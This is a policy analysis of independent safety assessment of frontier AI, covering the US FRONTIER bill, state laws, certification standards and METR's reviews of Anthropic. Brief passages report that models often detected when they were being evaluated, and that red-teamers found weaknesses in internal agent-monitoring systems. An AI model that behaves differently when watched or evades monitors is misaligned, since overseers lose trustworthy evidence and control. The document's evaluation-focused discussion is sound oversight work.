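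Read literally, this test lets more valuable models be more dangerous. Suppose a disaster would cost $2 trillion. A model with expected benefits of $100 billion would pass with a 4% chance of causing it, because the expected loss is $80 billion. A model with expected benefits of $10 billion would fail with a 1% chance, because the expected loss is $20 billion. Regulators also weigh benefits against risks when they approve drugs, but the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit. With AI, much of the benefit would go to the developer and its customers, and people who have never used the model could die.

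The Under Secretary could use the minimum requirements for assessments to limit this problem, for example by capping the acceptable probability of disaster regardless of the benefits. The estimates would still be rough, and much of the information about benefits would come from the developer.

#### How the reports work

An assessor must report at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks require it:

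1. The assessor sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days the developer tells the assessor what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within seven more days the assessor gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response and the assessor's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

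Sending the report to the client and the government at the same time improves on most of the older schemes. The FDA, for example, sees a device file only after the assessor has had the maker fix faults in it. An assessor under the FRONTIER bill could still show its client a draft first, unless the Under Secretary's rules prevent it. The public would also learn more than patients learn about hospital inspections, and federal or state officials could challenge excessive redactions.

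If the assessor decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because a model has shown new abilities, it must file another report within seven days rather than wait for the next scheduled one.

The Under Secretary can also order a repeat assessment at any time to check an assessor's findings, see whether the developer has fixed a fault, or follow up after an incident. Nothing requires this to happen regularly, and even regular repeats would be too few to give a reliable error rate. Suppose six developers were big enough to need a licensed assessor and the government repeated the assessments behind both of each developer's reports every year. If the 12 repeats found no missed faults, the true rate of misses could still plausibly be about 25%. The government would learn more by reading the reports closely and arguing with the assessors about them.

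An assessor that finds a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development or use. A bad report doesn't block a model by itself, because a public official makes the final decision, as at the FDA. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional suspension order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding.

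#### Licences and immunity

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The bill doesn't prescribe the methods, so assessors can compete to design better ones. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if, among other things, the assessor departs significantly from its own plan, loses its independence or fails to keep up with the technology.

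An assessor also loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it shows that it identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. This gives assessors a good reason to report faults, but also a reason to report every conceivable weakness, since a long list is the easiest way to protect their licence. The government would then have to work out which warnings mattered.

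The independence test will be hard to meet, because developers choose and pay their assessors. If six developers were split evenly among three assessors, losing one client would halve an assessor's income from this work. The bill leaves the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary and calls for annual GAO reports on whether assessors are independent.

The duty to hire a licensed assessor begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first assessor with capacity to take a client. This avoids the EU's problem of having a deadline but no assessors, though it also removes much of the pressure to license any. If only one assessor has qualified when the duty begins, it will have no competitors, and the government will find it very hard to remove.

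Licensed assessors are also immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that result from wilful misconduct. People who lose only property therefore can't sue the assessor. Victims who can sue must prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence in a federal court. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects the makers of emergency vaccines and drugs.

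If an assessor had a developer's test logs but never read them, and a disaster followed, the victims would have to show that the omission was deliberate, because carelessness wouldn't be enough. TÜV's auditors similarly had access to PIP's purchasing records, and French courts held TÜV liable for much less than a deliberate omission.

There is a reasonable case for some immunity, since a new assessor with a few million dollars in revenue couldn't insure itself against a disaster costing more than $1 billion. A cap on damages would solve that problem and still leave the assessor something to lose. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers and none for assessors, so an assessor mainly risks losing its licence. Developers get no immunity from passing an assessment, so victims could still sue them.

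#### Supporters and opponents

Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, praised the FRONTIER bill for setting one public standard and letting licensed assessors compete to test against it. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that rules fixed in law would fall behind the technology. Fathom may well be right, but it has spent two years promoting laws that create work for organisations like the one it hoped to become, so legislators should also hear the argument from people with less to gain.

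Some developers also want outside assessment. The Assembly committee quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by qualified third parties, with the government able to block unsafe releases, as the FAA can with aircraft. Anthropic's proposal would have the evaluator publish its own review of the developer's risk report, with few restrictions, whereas the bill has the developer publish the assessor's report after redacting it.

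The main objections to SB 813 in 2025 also apply to the FRONTIER bill. One was that assessors might lower their standards to win clients, and that concern is, if anything, stronger here because there would be only a handful of very rich clients. A coalition of consumer, child advocacy and technology groups also objected to giving private bodies so much power to decide what counts as acceptable risk. The bill partly addresses this by putting a definition in the statute and having officials approve each assessor's methods, but the definition is loose enough that assessors would still make most of the important judgements.

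The most contentious part is probably pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides state law. Trahan's office says states could no longer impose new obligations on frontier AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. "New" could refer only to future laws, but the summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

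Supporters of pre-emption can point to TechNet's complaint about conflicting state rules. Illinois and the federal bill don't cover the same companies. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $900 million on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill. Opponents can object that states have acted while Congress hasn't. The first federal compliance audits would be due a year after enactment, so if pre-emption began immediately, Illinois would lose its audit well before the federal ones were due.

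SB 813 and AB 1405 would probably survive, since SB 813 imposes no duties on developers and AB 1405 regulates auditors. A court might have to decide how much of the two bills counts as regulating outside audits of frontier AI.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will die, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and restart the committee process. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, so it has a fair chance of coming back, perhaps with a narrower immunity or a different rule on state law. The state laws stand until Congress passes something.

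| Law or bill | Who needs an assessment | Against what | By whom | Who pays | What a pass is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most Annex III uses | Developers of the system | The Act's requirements | The developer itself | The developer | Permission to sell |
| EU AI Act, biometric systems | Developers of the system | The Act's requirements | A notified body, or the developer if it has fully applied harmonised standards | The developer | Permission to sell |
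| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Makers of the product | The Act and the product's own law | Whoever the product law specifies, often a notified body | The maker | Permission to sell |
| California SB 813 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Standards the state identifies | An assessor the state has designated | The developer | The audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large model developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The law, including the developer's own plan | An independent auditor | The developer | It meets a yearly duty |
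| FRONTIER bill, large developers | Those over the $50 million and $1 billion thresholds | The developer's own plan | An independent auditor, who needs no federal licence | The developer | It meets a yearly duty |
| FRONTIER bill, very large developers | Those over the $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds | Whether the benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk | An assessor with a federal licence | The developer | It meets a continuing duty and gives no immunity |

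## What an AI assessor can establish

A favourable report on an AI developer could mean that the company has sensible procedures, that it kept the promises in its own safety plan, or that its model is safe enough to use. The Illinois audit covers the plan. Under the federal FRONTIER bill, licensed assessors would also judge the risk. Assessors know how to check some of these things much better than others.

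| What the assessor certifies | Evidence it needs | How settled the methods are |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has a sound management system | Policies, risk assessments, records and interviews | Fairly settled, with international standards for the system and for its certifiers |
| The developer followed its published safety plan | The plan, and records of tests, decisions and releases | Partly settled, since auditors often compare records with a document, but many plans are vague |
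| The model's risk is acceptable | Tests of the model and its safeguards, knowledge of how people will use it, and a limit on acceptable risk | Unsettled, with few agreed tests and no agreed limit |

### Certifying the management system

An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines that a company uses to control the risks of its AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for these systems. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, assesses the risks, chooses controls to reduce them and lists the controls in a statement of applicability. A certifier then checks that the company has covered the significant risks and follows its own routines.

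Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2025). India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of the standard's clauses in the checklist it uses to examine certifiers, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). An auditor needs four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year with AI systems, 24 hours of training and some practice in auditing management systems. Someone who reviews a hip implant's design for an EU notified body needs two years with that technology. The lower requirement for AI auditors is defensible because they judge the company's procedures rather than the AI itself. But BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* calls this "a new certification market", and for about the first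 two years a team leader can count information-security audits in place of AI ones.

The conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than Medicare's, which still let accreditors sell hospitals some advice. A certifier can't sell its clients consulting on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and it can't do their internal audits. Before the audit, it must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If it decides it can't audit the system properly without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the client provides access. This rule is sensible, but a certifier that insists on access delays its fee and may lose it.

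A certificate follows the usual three-year cycle for management systems. It must state that it doesn't authorise the client to label its products, and NABCB's checklist says that the audit "is not a legal compliance audit". So a company could hold a valid certificate while its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, as long as it had a working routine for finding and fixing such faults. TÜV Rheinland similarly approved PIP's quality system for years while PIP was filling breast implants with the wrong gel.

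European standards bodies seem to accept that a management certificate isn't enough for the riskiest uses. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) names ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems. Those bodies also need a product standard to apply, and the EU's harmonised standards for AI are late.

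### Comparing a developer with its own plan

Many leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they will test for and the safeguards they will add. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company followed its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework controls the risks well enough. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission compliance reviews before the paper appeared.

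Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing, before every release, whether the model could help people make biological weapons. The assessor gets a list of the year's releases, finds the test record for each, checks the dates and interviews some of the staff who ran the tests. The list is the weak point, because the company supplies it. An assessor could look for missing models in the company's records of computing use, since a model left off the list would still have needed a lot of computing power. Comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implant output would have caught that fraud in the same way.

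King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares this work to checking that a student's essay answers the question, which takes far less effort than judging whether its argument is sound. The comparison is probably right about the effort, but the assessor needs a promise specific enough to check, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers' claims about their safeguards are often vague. No assessor can say whether a company kept a promise to take appropriate measures, for example. Assessors could at least list the promises that were too vague to check, which might push developers to write more specific ones.

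### Judging whether the risk is acceptable

To decide whether the risk that a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon is acceptable, an assessor would need to know:

- what the model can do with its safeguards switched off
- how well the safeguards hold up against people who try to get round them
- how many people would try, and how much the model's help would matter to them
- how much risk the public should have to accept.

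Testers can measure the first two, though imperfectly. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst thing testers get a model to do is only a lower bound on the worst it could do. The third depends on factors outside the model, such as how hard it is to buy the materials, and governments probably know more about those than private assessors do. The fourth is a political question, and the FRONTIER bill leaves much of it to the assessor.

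Even without an agreed limit, an assessor can usefully examine the developer's argument that the risk is low and say whether the evidence supports it. Most published outside reviews have done roughly this.

### Why AI strains the older schemes

A Medicare surveyor who finds that nobody has inspected a hospital's fire alarm can look up the rule the hospital broke, but AI has few such rules. Brundage and colleagues report that the criteria for passing an evaluation are often implicit, and that organisations differ a lot on what counts as a dangerous ability. So two competent assessors could test the same model and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

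Models also change after the assessment. Developers train them further, alter them to run more cheaply or combine several copies in a new product, often before outside evaluators can examine the new version. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An EU AI Act certificate for a biometric system can last four years if nobody reports a substantial change. They propose that each finding should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. They also want automated checks that detect changes without relying on the company's word.

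The risk also depends on what people do with a model. One customer might use it to write birthday cards and another to move money. The assessor of a hip implant knows how it will be used, but a model's assessor can't foresee every product that customers will build on it. This is an argument for assessing the riskiest products separately, as the EU AI Act does, in addition to any assessment of the underlying model.

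A company can use a stronger model internally than the one it sells, and the internal model may be the greater concern. An assessor therefore needs access to unreleased models and confidential records, which developers have good reasons to guard. In tests during 2026, leading models often detected that they were being evaluated, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

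### What evaluators were given and what they found

Outside evaluators mostly work with much less than they need. Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator can see of the model | What the company tells the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Its answers to the evaluator's questions (black-box access) | Very little |
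| AL2 | Some of its workings as well, such as its reasoning steps (grey-box) | A substantial amount |
| AL3 | Its full internal workings (white-box) | Comprehensive information |

According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only black-box access as of January 2026. They rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model, and often had only days. Some developers updated the model during a test, which invalidated the earlier results, and some set usage limits too low for proper testing. Even so, government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems before release that developers then fixed, so fairly short tests can be worth doing.

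Much of the public evidence on deeper reviews comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the company had good reasons to withhold material from the public. METR (2026) got similar access for a report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

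The most instructive review concerned a different danger, that a model might automate research and so lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that most of the company's tests of the model's autonomy were saturated, meaning the model scored too well for them to show the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Even if 16 randomly chosen staff all gave the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could plausibly disagree.

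METR (2026) criticised the survey's size, wording and answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

A certificate marked only "pass" would have hidden all of this. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its evidence was poor. An overseer needs to know both, because the same weak method might produce a wrong answer for the next model. METR's reassurance came partly from events after the release, and an assessor that has to decide before release won't have that evidence.

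METR has also tested safeguards directly. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported similar results at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked for three weeks with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Reading a description of the monitoring would probably have revealed much less.

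The developers agreed to all of these reviews and decided what to share, so the findings are weak evidence of what a reluctant company might hide. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to make such limits clear to readers. At the lowest level, which they call the peak of current practice, the assessor relies heavily on information from the company. At the second, it sees more confidential material and examines the company as a whole. Only the highest could rule out serious deception, and neither of the top two is feasible yet. So a developer as dishonest as PIP could probably get a favourable report today.

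### Who could do the work

For management systems and ordinary computer security, there are plenty of established auditors. For the risks of the most capable models, Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessment:

| Organisation | Approximate size in January 2026 | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff, with £66 million a year | Government testing |
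| METR | 21 to 50 staff | Ability to work alone, and loss of control |
| Apollo Research | 15 to 20 staff | Deception by models |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Much less funding than the UK institute | Government testing |

Supply is growing. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But demand is growing too. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* includes a first-person statement, apparently by someone at METR, that METR and other independent organisations are "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments ask for.

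METR doesn't charge developers. It is funded mostly by donations, refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, and has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. The UK institute also funds it. It does accept a lot of free use of the companies' models. On paper, this funding arrangement avoids the usual worry about assessors taking fees from the companies they assess.

It doesn't remove the dependence on developers, though. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of models since 2023. METR did 12 in partnership with the developer, and the other three covered Chinese models that anyone can download, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. METR's review of Anthropic's survey suggests that it may well be frank with its partners,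 but a legal right of access would protect an evaluator that wanted to be franker.

People in the field have ties as well. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage, used to head policy research at OpenAI and has since founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing (Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that the group plans some pilot audits but isn't trying to be the auditor. His co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing* include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who know the field first-hand and would also gain work if governments required audits. A ban on former developers' staff would probably exclude many of the people best able to judge a model. Waiting periods and public disclosure of past jobs would deprive the field of much less expertise.

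An assessor also has to keep secrets that rivals and hostile governments would like to have. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know the most sensitive facts about unreleased models, which they refer to by codename. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive. A developer could still fairly cite such incidents as grounds for refusing access, so an overseer should set security rules for assessors and check that they follow them, which would give developers less reason to refuse.

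### What ten reports a year can show

Medicare can estimate how often its accreditors miss faults because it has thousands of hospitals to sample, but AI has only a handful of leading developers, too few to sample in the same way.

Suppose five developers are each assessed twice a year, producing ten reports. The overseer pays for a second assessment of every one and finds no errors. Even then, it couldn't rule out with 95% confidence an error rate of about 26%, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no errors in ten reports (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

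If two assessors wrote five reports each a year, and the overseer repeated every assessment without finding an error, it still couldn't rule out an error rate of about 45% for either assessor. Showing that the overall rate was below 5% would take 59 clean repeats in a row, or six years of reports, by which time the models, the methods and most of the staff would have changed. Repeating every assessment would also double the demand on the few hundred people who can do this work. Where there is no agreed pass mark, the overseer may not be able to tell whether a disagreement between two assessors is an error or a difference of judgement.

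Sampling works better for facts than for whole reports. If each report made 100 factual statements, such as the date of a test or who approved a release, ten reports a year would contain 1,000. Checking 150 of them at random and finding no mistakes would suggest an error rate below about 2%. This would help catch an assessor that skips its checks, as TRUSTe did, but it wouldn't show whether the assessor was right that the risk was acceptable.

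The overseer therefore has to judge the substance of each report, much as METR did with Anthropic's, by checking whether the tests were hard enough, whether they support the conclusion, and what the assessor didn't see. This is feasible because there are so few reports. If four experts spent six weeks on each, ten reports would take 240 weeks of work, or about five full-time staff. Staff able to argue with the assessors would cost a good deal more than ordinary inspectors, but still very little compared with what the developers spend.

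### Letting licensed assessors compete

Most of the American bills build on the idea that the government should set goals and license competing private assessors to check whether they are met. King traces this idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Fathom, which takes no corporate donations, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that this approach keeps the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate. Developers who opted in to Fathom's version would get a trusted signal and legal clarity.

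Competition among assessors should encourage better methods, which the field needs because it has so few good ones. King also expects it to attract engineers from AI companies and insurers, and to put slow or incompetent assessors at a disadvantage, since no developer would want to hire them. But developers may also avoid strict assessors. New York's garages and the bond rating agencies competed for business from the customers they judged, and both became more lenient. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

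King replies that an assessor caught doing biased or shoddy work would lose its licence. That would be a strong deterrent if officials could detect shoddy work and would act on it. But with ten reports a year, shoddy work is hard to detect, and officials would hesitate to remove one of only two or three licensed firms. A better reply is that assessors could compete for the government's work instead of the developers'. Officials would choose the assessor for each developer and give more work to assessors with better methods. This would keep most of what King and Fathom want from competition, although developers would lose their choice of assessor.

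### A clearinghouse that assigns the assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, pay them from an opt-in industry fee, and decide which auditor examines which developer. This resembles the random draw and central pool in Gujarat, except that the plants there had to take part.

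The opt-in fee is the obvious weakness. A developer that expects a bad report can stay out, and one that gets a bad report can leave and stop paying. The clearinghouse would then have the same reason as any client-pays assessor to keep its clients happy. Supporters could reply that government buyers might refuse to deal with developers outside the scheme, or that Congress could make the fee compulsory. A compulsory fee is the stronger answer, and it wouldn't cost developers much. Five companies that had only just passed the FRONTIER bill's threshold of $5 billion in revenue over three years would have combined revenue of more than $8 billion a year. A levy of $50 million a year would take about 0.6% of that and would be of the same order as the UK institute's budget.

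Political control is harder to deal with. The Federation expects recent Supreme Court decisions to erode the independence of federal agencies, which is partly why it wants private auditors to do the assessments. But a president who controlled the clearinghouse could influence which auditor a favoured company got. Random assignment would limit this, as long as officials couldn't accredit only friendly auditors.

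Brundage and colleagues list other ways to pay, including through insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. They recommend more research rather than any one payment model because there is so little evidence. Insurers would have a reason to want accurate reports, but only about losses up to the policy limit. An insurer that covered $500 million of damage would have no financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $1 billion or $1 trillion.

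### Testing by the government

A government could also test models itself. Its testers wouldn't depend on a developer's fee or goodwill, and they could use secret knowledge about weapons that no private assessor has. Brundage and colleagues accept that the British and American institutes do valuable work, but argue against relying mainly on governments because most struggle to hire and keep enough experts or to move as fast as the industry. They also don't want one institution to hold so much power over AI.

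Britain's experience suggests that money solves much of the hiring problem. By their own figures, the UK institute has more technical staff than METR and Apollo Research have employees combined. The American centre is weaker because of choices that Congress could change. It has no power to regulate, and King notes that the draft bill preceding FRONTIER would have authorised $100 million a year for it. He would rather the centre supply shared testing methods and leave assessments to licensed private firms.

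The risk of concentrated power is harder to address, because governments are rarely neutral about AI. A government may want its own country's companies to win, or want a model for its armed forces that a careful tester would hold back. Publishing the results would help outsiders spot this bias. The UK institute already publishes more about its methods and findings than its counterparts do, though some of what it learns about weapons will have to stay secret.
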